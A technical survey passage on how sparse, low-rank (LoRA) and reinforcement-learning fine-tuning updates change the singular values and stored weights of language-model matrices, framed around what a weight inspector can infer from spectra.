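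The singular values need a bound on the spectral norm of the update. Let m be the size of the largest change, R the largest number of changes in any row and C the largest number in any column. Then

‖ΔW‖ ≤ m√(RC).

This follows from the definition of the spectral norm, which is the largest value of the sum of yᵢ ΔWᵢⱼ xⱼ over unit vectors x and y. Each changed entry contributes at most m|yᵢ||xⱼ|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total is at most m√(Σxⱼ² · Σyᵢ²), where both sums run over the changed entries. The first sum counts xⱼ² once for each change in column j, so at most C times. Since the squares of x add up to 1, the first sum is at most C. Similarly, the second sum is at most R.

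*Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition* (Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2009) proves a version of the bound that uses the larger of R and C, and shows that a pattern with the same number of changes in every row and column can reach it. *Robust Matrix Decomposition with Outliers* (2010) weighs row counts against column counts, which leads to the square-root form above.

An update's spectral norm depends on how its changes are spread as well as how many there are, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues stress, so the inspector needs to know both. Suppose an update makes 4096 changes, each equal to m. The spectral norm is m if the changes lie on the diagonal, but 64m if they fill a single row or a 64-by-64 block.

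Suppose an update changes 20% of the entries in the reference matrix by 0.0001 each, which is close to the smallest change BF16 can store for a weight of typical size. If the changes are evenly spread, each row and column contains about 819 of them, so the spectral norm of the update is at most 0.0001 × 819 ≈ 0.082. No singular value can change by more than this amount, which is 3.2% of the largest singular value.

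The update reaches this norm if all changes have the same sign, but the largest singular value of the reference matrix would hardly move, because a uniform shift is unrelated to the matrix's singular vectors. If the sign of every change instead matched the top pair of singular vectors, the largest singular value would rise by about 0.05, not the full 0.082, because the entries of those vectors are unequal in size.

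Random signs have far less effect. Bandeira and van Handel (2014), in *Sharp nonasymptotic bounds on the norm of random matrices with independent entries*, show that the spectral norm of such a matrix is about twice the square root of the summed variances in a row, as long as no single entry dominates. Here that gives

2 × 0.0001 × √819 ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.2% of the largest singular value. The worst case is 14 times as large, although both updates change the same number of weights by the same amount.

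The Frobenius norm of the update is 0.183 regardless of the signs. By Mirsky's bound, the root-mean-square shift over all singular values is at most 0.183/64 ≈ 0.003, and at most 13 of the 4096 values can move by 0.05 or more. So an update of this kind can't explain a median singular value 5% away from its expected value, even though the update may have full rank.

Sparsity also limits how many singular values an update can reduce to zero. The rigidity of a matrix is the minimum number of entries one must change to lower its rank to a given level. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that for almost every n by n matrix, lowering the rank to k requires changing (n − k)² entries, however large the changes are. Halving the rank of the reference matrix would require changing a quarter of its entries, and changing 1% of them could remove at most 409 singular values. The result applies only to singular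 values of exactly zero and does not prevent a sparser update from making more singular values very small.

### Fewer changes have to be larger

An update that changes fewer entries must make larger changes to move the singular values by the same amount. Suppose the singular values of the reference matrix moved by a root-mean-square of 0.1, about a tenth of the median. By Mirsky's bound, the update must have a Frobenius norm of at least 0.1 × 64 = 6.4. If it changes a fraction f of the entries, those changes must have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.0016/√f.

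If the changes are evenly spread and a single singular value moves by 1, the norm bound implies that the largest change is at least 1/(4096f). The last column of the table gives this minimum.

| Share of entries changed | Typical change, if all singular values move by about 0.1 | Largest change, if one singular value moves by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | at least 0.0016 | at least 0.00024 |
| 20% | at least 0.0035 | at least 0.0012 |
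| 1% | at least 0.016 | at least 0.024 |
| 0.1% | at least 0.049 | at least 0.24 |
| 0.024% (4096 entries) | at least 0.10 | at least 1.0 |

A typical change in the last row is at least five times the standard deviation of the entries. If the entries are normally distributed, only about 10 of the 16.8 million lie beyond five standard deviations. Adding 0.1 to 4096 entries would push about 2,000 more past that point, which a histogram would show clearly. Trained matrices have more extreme entries than a normal distribution, so for a real model the inspector would need a comparable model to judge the excess.

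The figures in the middle column are probably well below what a real sparse update would need. An update of the minimum size moves the singular values that far only if it shares the matrix's singular vectors, and a sparse update generally doesn't.

Concentrating the changes lowers the minimum in the last column. If 4096 changes fill a 64 × 64 block, each needs a size of only 1/64 ≈ 0.016 to give the update a spectral norm of 1. But that update has rank at most 64, so by interlacing it can change the share of singular values below any threshold by at most 1.6 percentage points. A sparse update with small changes can therefore move a few singular values noticeably, but not the bulk of the spectrum.

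### How intrinsic dimension is measured

Training can also restrict an update to a few free parameters, even if those parameters control every weight. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of such parameters needed to solve it. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduces the idea with a toy problem in which a vector of 1,000 entries is divided into ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave a 990-dimensional space of solutions, so the intrinsic dimension is 1,000 − 990 = 10.

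Nobody can count the conditions in this way for a neural network, so Li and colleagues estimate their number by training in random subspaces:

θ = θ₀ + Pz.

Here θ₀ is the list of all D starting weights, and P is a random D by d matrix that stays fixed. Training adjusts only the d numbers in z, which start at zero. The experimenter repeats the training with larger values of d until the model reaches a set standard, usually 90% of the performance of ordinary training, and takes the smallest d that reaches it as the estimate.

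For a network with 199,210 weights that classifies handwritten digits, the estimated intrinsic dimension was about 750, or 0.4% of the number of weights. Among 20 such networks of different widths and depths, the number of weights varied 24-fold but the intrinsic dimension only 1.33-fold. The estimate depends heavily on the performance required. When Li and colleagues required the full performance of a well-tuned baseline, the intrinsic dimension was sometimes nearly as high as the number of weights.

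Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained language models, with the pretrained weights as θ₀. Storing a dense P with 1,000 columns for RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, would have taken 1.42 terabytes, so they used a structured random matrix that a program can apply without storing it. In their main version, a few of the d numbers also set how strongly each layer changes.

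Aghajanyan and colleagues tested models on MRPC, a task with about 3,700 training examples in which the model must decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. RoBERTa-Large reached 90% of its full fine-tuning performance with 207 free numbers. The smaller RoBERTa-Base needed 896, and BERT-Base, an older model, needed 1,608. On a similar task with about 363,000 examples, RoBERTa-Large needed 774. The 90% standard is fairly easy to meet because the task has only two possible answers and a guess is often right. But Aghajanyan and colleagues call their estimate crude and think the true figure is probably much lower, because a random subspace is an inefficient choice.

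They also trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension every 10,000 steps. On six tasks, it fell steadily as pretraining continued, so it might indicate how long a model was pretrained. But an inspector would have to run many fine-tunes to measure it, and the evidence comes from a single training run. Larger models also had lower values, so any calibration would have to account for model size.

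These experiments changed nearly all the weights. The update Pz is a linear combination of the columns of P, and each column has an entry for every weight. *Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks* (2026), which applies the method to models that predict the properties of materials, states that it does not identify a sparse subset of the weights. A low intrinsic dimension does not imply a low-rank update either. Even with d = 1, the update to each weight matrix is a multiple of a fixed random matrix, which almost certainly has full rank.

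### What later work has made of it

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of good solutions with probability 1. Under this definition, any bounded solution set has an intrinsic dimension equal to the number of weights, because a random lower-dimensional plane can always miss it. The low values found in practice depend on accepting approximate solutions or a small chance of failure, and the paper proposes variants of the definition that allow for both.

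Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, estimate the required d without running the whole series of experiments. They approximate the loss around a solution by a quadratic bowl. In the simplest version of their estimate, a direction of curvature λ adds

λR²/(λR² + 2ε)

to the required dimension, where R is the distance from the starting weights to the solution and ε is the excess loss that one tolerates. A steep direction counts as almost one and a flat direction as almost zero. The required dimension is therefore low if only a few directions are steep, but it rises with the distance and with the demands on accuracy. A fuller version also takes into account whether the solution lies along steep or flat directions. Cheng and colleagues explicitly do not claim that a few thousand numbers are enough to train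 every large network.

The most extreme result so far comes from reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. Training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%. They attribute this gap to supervised examples containing much detail that is irrelevant to the task, while the reward depends only on what is relevant.

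Part of the gain may come from how the team measured the baseline. Another comparison in the same paper uses a baseline from other researchers, in which the model already scores 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning. But the evidence is not limited to GSM8K. Averaged across six mathematics benchmarks, training 196 parameters gave 87% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

TinyLoRA produces low-rank updates. It takes the top r singular directions of each weight matrix and recombines them through a weighted sum of fixed random r by r matrices, training only the coefficients of that sum. Several weight matrices can share the same coefficients. This construction limits the rank of each update to r, so interlacing applies. The limit does not depend on the number of trained coefficients, which is 13 here.

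### Why a low intrinsic dimension does not fix the spectrum

Even given these results, fine-tuning on a simple task can substantially change the spectrum. The simplest example is multiplying a weight matrix by a constant, which takes one free number and changes every singular value. With a factor of 1.1, the largest singular value of the reference matrix goes from 2.56 to 2.82, the median from 1.034 to 1.137 and the Frobenius norm from 81.9 to 90.1. The update is 0.1W, which has full rank. Only scale-invariant statistics, such as the stable rank and the tail exponent, stay the same.

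A step in a single random direction can also raise all the singular values by about 10%, for example by adding an independent random matrix with a Frobenius norm of 37.5 to the reference matrix. One free parameter is therefore enough to make this change. Only the length of the step and its effect on performance rule it out, since a random step that large would probably ruin a trained model.

A theorem by Araya and colleagues shows that the intrinsic dimension of a set of solutions stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the space of weights, so it contains no information about the size of the weights. For example, doubling every weight in every solution would double all norms and singular values but leave the intrinsic dimension unchanged.

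Training few numbers also doesn't keep the update short. In the toy problem of Li and colleagues, the shortest update from a random start to a solution changes all 1,000 entries. In a random subspace of 20 dimensions, the nearest solution is typically about 10 times as far away. In one of 10 dimensions, the minimum, it is almost 50 times as far. A random direction points mostly along directions that don't help meet the ten conditions, so the step has to be long. Fine-tuning with few free numbers can thus need a larger change in the weights than training all the weights.

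The experiments do show how much freedom a task leaves. If about 200 conditions describe a good solution on MRPC, RoBERTa-Large can still move in hundreds of millions of directions and perform well on the task. Keeping a matrix's Frobenius norm fixed adds one condition, and keeping all the singular values of the reference matrix fixed adds 4096, which is few compared with the matrix's 16.8 million entries. This count is a heuristic, since the conditions could conflict, but it suggests that a model can learn a simple task without changing these statistics.

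If a developer blames a fine-tune for unusual norms, the task's low intrinsic dimension gives the inspector reason to doubt that the task required a large shift. It does not prove that the fine-tune didn't cause one, because training may have moved the weights much further than the task required.

### From intrinsic dimension to LoRA

*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) describes these findings as the motivation for LoRA, and He and colleagues trace LoRA to the hypothesis that fine-tuning updates have a low "intrinsic rank". The findings are consistent with this hypothesis but do not imply it, because they show that a few random full-rank directions are enough to learn a task, whereas LoRA assumes that a low-rank update is enough.

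The parameter counts are not comparable either. A rank-one LoRA update to the reference matrix trains 8,192 numbers, about 40 times as many as the random-subspace method used for all of RoBERTa-Large on MRPC. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* nevertheless measures intrinsic dimension by the size of the smallest successful LoRA adapter, because random subspaces are hard to train in large models. Its figures and those of Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore describe different sets of possible updates. LoRA's success is separate evidence that low-rank updates can work, but it does not show that full fine-tuning produces them.

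Several later adapters achieve a high rank while training few numbers. MELoRA, described by He and colleagues, places small adapters in blocks along the diagonal of the update. On the reference matrix, 16 blocks of rank 16 train as many numbers as an ordinary rank-16 LoRA, but the update can have rank 256. This raises the limit on how much the share of singular values below a threshold can change from 0.39 to 6.25 percentage points.

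Another adapter, HiRA, multiplies each pretrained weight by the matching entry of a low-rank matrix and adds the result to the weight. If every entry of that matrix is 0.1, the matrix has rank one, but the update is 0.1W, which has the same rank as W and increases every singular value by 10%. An adapter's declared rank therefore limits the rank of the update only if the adapter adds its low-rank matrix directly to the weights, as LoRA does.

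## What LoRA does to real weight matrices

By interlacing, a rank-r LoRA update can raise the r largest singular values without limit, but it can move each of the others no further than the original value r places away in the ranking. Only measurement can show how far real adapters move them, so researchers compare tuned matrices with their base matrices.

### Matching singular vectors before and after tuning

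*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual procedure for finding intruder dimensions, which are high-ranking output singular vectors of the tuned matrix that don't closely match any in the base matrix. It decomposes both matrices and compares each of the tuned matrix's top k output singular vectors with every output singular vector of the base matrix. A vector counts as an intruder dimension if its highest cosine similarity is below a threshold ε, such as 0.5. *Beyond LoRA* (2026) uses the absolute value of the similarity because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.

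A singular value can change a lot without producing an intruder. In the earlier sections, the rank-one update to the small matrix raised its largest singular value from 6.71 to 9.85, but the new top output direction has a similarity of 0.999 with the old one because the update pointed almost the same way. An intruder also can appear only in many dimensions. In two dimensions, every direction has a similarity of at least 0.71 with one of two perpendicular directions, whereas in 4096 dimensions the best match for a random direction is typically only about 0.06.

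This test requires the base matrix, so an inspector who has only the finished model cannot run it.

### Where intruders appear

Shuttleworth and colleagues tuned RoBERTa-base on six text-classification tasks. They also examined published versions of LLaMA2-7B tuned on mathematics or code, and of LLaMA-7B tuned to follow instructions. They tested the top 10 singular vectors of each weight matrix.

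LLaMA2-7B had intruders at LoRA ranks up to 256, and RoBERTa-base consistently had them at ranks up to 16. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. LoRA at rank 2048 on mathematics also produced almost none, and its results closely resembled those of full fine-tuning. The RoBERTa models reached similar accuracy with both methods, so a worse fit to the task does not explain why LoRA produced more intruders. *VeFA* (2025) also found intruders in RoBERTa-large models tuned with LoRA on several language-understanding tasks.

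When Shuttleworth and colleagues looked beyond the top 10 vectors, LoRA usually still produced more intruders than full fine-tuning. The one exception was LLaMA2-7B tuned on code, where the two methods gave similar counts throughout the matrix. They suggest that code differs so much from the pretraining text that full fine-tuning also has to make large changes.

Intruders among the lower-ranking vectors do not contradict the interlacing limits, which apply to singular values and not to their directions.

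The number of intruders also depends on the training settings. With RoBERTa-base at rank 8, higher learning rates produced more intruders but similar final accuracy. When the scaling constant α was set to twice the rank (α = 2r), RoBERTa models of rank 64 had few or no intruders, but with α fixed at 8, models of every rank had them. During training, an intruder's singular value grew gradually and its direction kept changing.

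The number of intruders also correlates with forgetting, which the team measured in RoBERTa as a higher loss on text like the pretraining data. In the learning-rate experiment, the rank correlation was 0.97. To test whether intruders caused the forgetting, the team multiplied the singular value of the top intruder in each matrix by a factor below 1.

| Model and task | LoRA rank | Factor | Change in task accuracy | Change in forgetting |
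|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.5 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.9 | 0.0% | −10.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |

Shrinking a neighbouring pretrained direction instead increased forgetting, which supports the causal claim. Task performance fell slightly when the intruder was shrunk mildly, but considerably when it was shrunk strongly at rank 16. Much of an intruder's singular value can therefore be unnecessary for the task, which makes it a poor measure of how much the model learned from fine-tuning.

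### How strong a new direction has to be

These results agree with the theory. If an intruder direction ranks third, the old third direction becomes the fourth, and each later direction also moves down one place. Interlacing limits this shift to r places.

For the reference matrix, an unrelated direction has to exceed a strength of 1.28 before it shows above the bulk. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) calculated this threshold for real matrices from their measured singular values. They then scaled 18 trained adapters up and down until intruders appeared. The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of the layers tested.

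That figure is less impressive than it looks, since assigning every layer its adapter's median threshold gives 83%, although the median is known only after the scan. The theory also predicts which layers have intruders at the adapter's normal strength. Given one layer with intruders and one without, it ranked them correctly 89% of the time on average. Real intruders mostly appeared at a lower strength than predicted, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

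With the same training recipe at rank 256, intruders appeared in 91% of the adapted layers of Mistral-7B, 8–17% of those in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and none of those in OLMo-2-7B. The absence of intruders therefore does not rule out a LoRA fine-tune, even when the inspector has the base model.

Full fine-tuning on the same data spread the update over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. The strongest new direction reached only 0.5% of the threshold in a typical Qwen layer and 0.8% in a typical Llama layer. Xie and Alanwar attribute the contrast with LoRA to concentration, because LoRA puts comparable energy into at most r directions. Tests with synthetic updates of equal size support this explanation. An update concentrated in one unrelated direction created intruders at about the predicted strength, while one spread over 16 directions had to be three times as large to create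 them.

However, their figures suggest that the LoRA updates were also larger. The full fine-tuning update had a Frobenius norm of at most about 15% of the threshold at which intruders appeared, if none of its other directions was much stronger. In the rank-256 Llama adapter for mathematics, the strongest direction alone typically exceeded half that threshold. Either way, LoRA can leave more conspicuous changes at the top of the spectrum than full fine-tuning does.

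In theory, a LoRA update can raise the largest singular values without limit, but raising them too far makes the model unusable. Xie and Alanwar measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. On general text, the Llama adapter's perplexity was 6.3 at half its trained strength, 7.2 at its trained strength, 13.7 at double and 15,562 at four times. Across 16 adapters, the strength at which perplexity reached 1.5 times its original value was 0.8 to 2.3 times the strength at which intruders typically appeared.

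On the reference matrix, 2.3 times the threshold is a strength of about 3. A rank-16 update that raised the Frobenius norm by 10% would need 16 unrelated directions with a strength of about 9.4 each. If the reference matrix is a fair guide, such an update would probably ruin the model, so a developer who attributes a 10% excess in the norm to a rank-16 adapter also has to explain why the model still works. This argument is not a proof, because Xie and Alanwar scaled up finished adapters and did not train any to reach such strengths.

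Some newer methods deliberately keep adapters weaker. In *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, Wi and Park (2026) link forgetting to uncontrolled growth of the adapter's singular values. Their method limits this growth based on the pretrained model's spectrum. Xie and Alanwar set a limit for each layer of Mistral, which reduced the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77 without harming task performance. As these methods spread, the top of the spectrum may become a less reliable sign of LoRA, but the limits on how much LoRA can change the bulk remain the same.

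### Fewer directions than the declared rank

Adapters also concentrate their energy in fewer directions than their rank allows. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained adapters on RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large with ranks from 1 to the full width of the layer. The update's stable rank stayed in a narrow range as the declared rank rose.

Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, report a similar trend for effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after they are divided by their sum. It equals r if all r singular values are the same. In a small Qwen model, adapters of rank 896 had an average effective rank of 361, and the fraction of the declared rank in use fell as the declared rank rose.

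Effective rank and stable rank can differ greatly. Suppose a rank-256 update has one singular value of 1 and 255 of 0.1. Its stable rank is 3.6, but its effective rank is 243, because the 255 small values make up most of the sum of the singular values. An effective rank of 361 can therefore occur even when a few directions dominate.

*Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) shows the same contrast for single training steps. With rank-128 adapters on GPT-2 Small, a step changes both thin matrices, so the resulting weight update can have rank up to 256. The updates came close to that rank, but with the common AdamW optimiser their stable rank was low.

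The scaling parameter α also affects the update's effective rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a rank-768 adapter on RoBERTa-base, whose layers are 768 wide, so the rank limit hardly restricted the update. The effective rank was consistently below 50 with α fixed at 8 and above 100 with α = 2r. Full fine-tuning produced an effective rank above 400.

An inspector who has the adapter can use its spectrum to tighten the limits. For example, if the nonzero singular values of a rank-256 update to the reference matrix all equal 1, the update's Frobenius norm is 16, and Mirsky's bound limits the root-mean-square shift in the matrix's singular values to 0.25. If the update's spectral norm is still 1 but its stable rank is only 5, its Frobenius norm is √5 ≈ 2.2 and the limit falls to 0.035. An inspector who has neither the adapter nor the base weights can use only the declared rank.

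In *Spectral Surgery*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a few of the singular directions an adapter uses account for most of its effect on the task, while many others are neutral or harmful. They kept the directions fixed and changed only the singular values, 1,024 numbers in a Llama-3.1-8B adapter and 1,152 in a Qwen3-8B one. This improved accuracy on a commonsense test by up to 4.4 percentage points. Random changes to the singular values also sometimes helped, which suggests that training does not tune an adapter's spectrum precisely to the task.

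Sawada and Goyal question how much intruders matter. In their experiments, every method that learned the training mixture well, including full training of the same layers, put most of its singular-value mass on directions with no strong counterpart in the base matrix. This is compatible with Shuttleworth and colleagues' finding, because an update can consist mostly of new directions and still be too weak to displace the base matrix's top directions.

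### Do adapters reshape the standard deviations?

Ye, Tian and colleagues (2025) claim in *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* that LoRA fine-tuning quickly changes the standard deviations of a model's weight matrices to reflect the training data, while clusters of singular values stay fixed. This seems to conflict with the limits above, because if it were true of the finished weights, a light update could easily change a basic global statistic.

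Ye and colleagues computed the standard deviations from the product BA alone, without adding it to the base weights. They trained adapters for LLaMA3.2-1B and SmolLM2-1.7B on two datasets, for one pass with a learning rate of 0.0001. For each of seven types of matrix, they pooled the entries from all layers and took the standard deviation, then normalised the seven results to get a profile. Adapters for the two models had nearly identical profiles when trained on the same data. These profiles describe only the adapters, which can have any profile without noticeably changing the much larger base weights. The list of settings omits the LoRA rank and the scaling constant, so readers can't use it to calculate how far the finished weights moved.

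Raising the standard deviation of the reference matrix by 1% raises its squared Frobenius norm by 2%, or about 135. By interlacing, a rank-16 update can do this only if it raises the largest singular value from 2.56 to at least √(135/16) ≈ 2.9. If the update consists of 16 equally strong directions unrelated to the matrix, the largest singular value rises to about 3.5. Even a 1% shift from a rank-16 adapter should therefore be visible at the top of the spectrum to an inspector who knows the original spectrum.

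The result on clusters is also weak evidence. Ye and colleagues used only the top 16 or 64 singular values of each matrix, which leaves out the bulk of the spectrum. They normalised these values and sorted the matrices into two groups, but a matrix's spectrum can change considerably without the matrix switching groups.

### What an adapter reveals about its training data

DSiRe, the method Salama and colleagues used to predict dataset sizes, takes each layer of an image generator's adapter and finds the most similar spectrum among adapters whose dataset sizes are known. It then predicts the dataset size that is most common among these matches. In tests that included larger datasets than the one to six images mentioned earlier, it chose the correct size 86% of the time among six options between 1 and 50 images, and 92% of the time among five options between 1 and 1,000. Choosing from a short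 list, as in both tests, is easier than estimating an unknown number.

The signal is sensitive to the training recipe. When training also used mirrored copies of the images, accuracy on sets of 1 to 50 images fell from 86% to 60%. The direction of the relationship may also depend on the recipe. Salama and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, and smaller datasets gave larger updates. Shuttleworth and colleagues set a maximum number of passes over the data, so larger datasets generally meant more steps, and at rank 8 the larger datasets produced more intruders. An inspector would need to know the number of steps to infer dataset size from an adapter's spectrum.

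### Low-rank adapters in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, very small LoRA adapters can match full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compares the two methods on mathematics problems, using the correctness of the answer as the reward. With Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA reached the same peak performance even at rank 1. Larger experiments with Qwen3-8B gave almost identical learning curves for both methods. In supervised training, however, low-rank adapters fell behind full fine-tuning once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

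Thinking Machines Lab explains this by the amount of information in the reward. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt yields one bit, correct or incorrect, the run supplies about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the model has about 3 million parameters, so capacity is unlikely to be the limit. This rough count does not prove that training will find a good low-rank solution.

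Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that full reinforcement-learning updates mostly avoid a matrix's strongest singular directions and barely change its spectrum, so a small adapter can approximate them, at least in short runs. If so, an adapter that starts from the strongest directions should have no advantage. They tested this with PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that initialises its two thin matrices from the strongest singular directions of the base weights.

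Zhu and colleagues compared PiSSA with ordinary LoRA on a Qwen-based model with 1.5 billion weights, using ranks 8, 32 and 64 and three learning rates, for 200 steps each. PiSSA brought no clear gain on two mathematics competitions, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed earlier than LoRA. It also brought no clear gain on a Llama model with 3 billion weights. These results fit their explanation, but PiSSA's instability at high learning rates could have other causes.

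*Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that raising the LoRA rank in reinforcement learning can abruptly turn a working model into a collapsed one. Effective rank did not predict the collapse, since a failed rank-256 adapter could have a higher effective rank than a working rank-64 adapter.

The success of rank-1 adapters matters most to the inspector, because adding one to a 4096-wide matrix can change the share of singular values below any threshold by at most 0.024 percentage points. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model's mathematics substantially while leaving the bulk of every spectrum almost unchanged from pretraining.

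## How many weights and directions reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning (RL) can work with rank-1 adapters, which change weights in very few directions, but full fine-tuning does not restrict the update to so few. When weights are compared before and after full RL, most stored values are often exactly the same, yet the update has almost full rank. Both results depend heavily on how researchers count changed weights and directions.

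### Counting unchanged weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public BF16 checkpoints from before and after RL. They counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001. By this rule, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged in ten RL-trained models, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with RL for more than 8,000 steps without any SFT, 86.0% were unchanged. The researchers' broad definition of RL includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

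Reinforcement learning changed a similar share of the weights in nearly every weight matrix, and only the normalisation layers hardly changed. In the four models with reported ranks, the update matrices had on average 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank.

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether the unchanged weights mattered. They repeated two training runs from the same starting point, with the same data and settings, but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. One run used DPO and the other used PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps. The average test score was 41.9 for DPO, compared with 40.3 in the original run, and 72.2 for PRIME, compared with 69.8, so freezing the other weights did not lower the average score.

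The retrained models also had nearly the same weights as the originals, with 94.0% equal for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. But these figures include the frozen weights, which match almost automatically. If these runs left as many weights unchanged as the public DPO and PRIME checkpoints did (81.4% and 77.0%), only about 68% and 59% of the changed weights matched. All weights matched within a tolerance of 0.0001, but this is a lenient test because, at the learning rate of 0.0000005 used here, a weight has to take about 200 steps in the same direction to move that far.

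### The tolerance matters

Near 0.001, neighbouring BF16 numbers are only 0.0000076 apart, so a weight of that size can move to the next number and still count as unchanged under a tolerance of 0.00001. Above about 0.002, every stored change exceeds the tolerance. The tolerance therefore hides changes only in the smallest weights, which are also the ones that change most easily.

Mukherjee and colleagues also report counts with a tolerance of 0.00000001, which for BF16 weights is practically a test of exact equality. Of the methods in the table, KTO, DPO and ORPO train on preference data, while PPO and GRPO train on scores of the model's own answers.

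| Model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Mistral ORPO alpha | ORPO | 53.2% | 50.4% |

The highest figure, 96.0%, falls by 24 points under the stricter test, while the DeepSeek figure barely changes. The last model is outside the team's headline range under either test.

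Zhu and colleagues replace the fixed tolerance with a relative one. A weight counts as unchanged if

|w′ − w| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w|, |w′|).

Two different BF16 numbers always differ by more than 1/256, or 0.39%, of the larger one, so a weight passes this test only if its stored value did not change. By this measure, RL left 36.3% to 91.7% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. RL updates are still much sparser than SFT updates, but in several models RL changed more than half of the weights.

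Zhu and colleagues also examined different models, so the stricter rule alone does not explain the lower figures. Training length probably matters too. Five of their RL models started from the same model with 1.5 billion weights, and the lowest unchanged shares, 38.4% and 36.3%, came from two versions with unusually long RL training. In the PRIME run, by contrast, the unchanged share fell slowly and seemed to level off at around 80%.

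### Why small steps disappear

During RL, even most of the weights that end up unchanged receive a training signal. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models of up to 7 billion weights with RL on mathematics problems. They examined the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each weight and how strongly the loss responds, and found that about 99% of its entries were nonzero at each step.

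The size of each step depends on the optimiser. Adam, on which AdamW is based, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, so a gradient ten times as large produces about the same step. A steady gradient moves a weight by about the learning rate, here 0.000003. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that with the default settings no step can exceed ten times the learning rate.

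BF16 then hides most of these steps. As a rule of thumb, rounding removes a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, this can be worked out exactly:

1. The stored value changes only when the weight has moved by 0.000061, half the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers.
2. A typical step of 0.000003 covers about a twentieth of this distance. Even the largest possible step, 0.00003, covers only half of it.
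3. The weight therefore needs about 21 typical steps in the same direction. If the steps go up and down at random, it takes about 400 on average.

However, a single step can change the stored value of a weight of 0.0005. Few weights are that small. In the models Miahi and Belilovsky examined, 94.8% to 97.6% of weights were above 0.00077, the point beyond which a typical step can be too small to change the stored value.

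Steps hidden by rounding can still take effect later, because developers usually keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights during training. Small steps add up in that copy until the rounded value changes. If the only copy is in BF16, rounding erases them. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports this problem in models that control robots.

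The best-known figure from Miahi and Belilovsky, that about 99% of weights stay the same, is for a single optimiser step. Over eight steps, the share was still above 98%. These figures can't be compared with the 36% to 92% for whole training runs, because changes accumulate. If each step changed 1% of the weights at random, only about 2% would still have their original values after 400 steps.

In the PRIME run, about 7% of the weights differed between one saved checkpoint and the next. If each round of changes had been independent of the others, only 23% of the weights would have been untouched after twenty rounds, but about 80% kept their starting values. The same weights must therefore have changed repeatedly, or many changes must have reversed.

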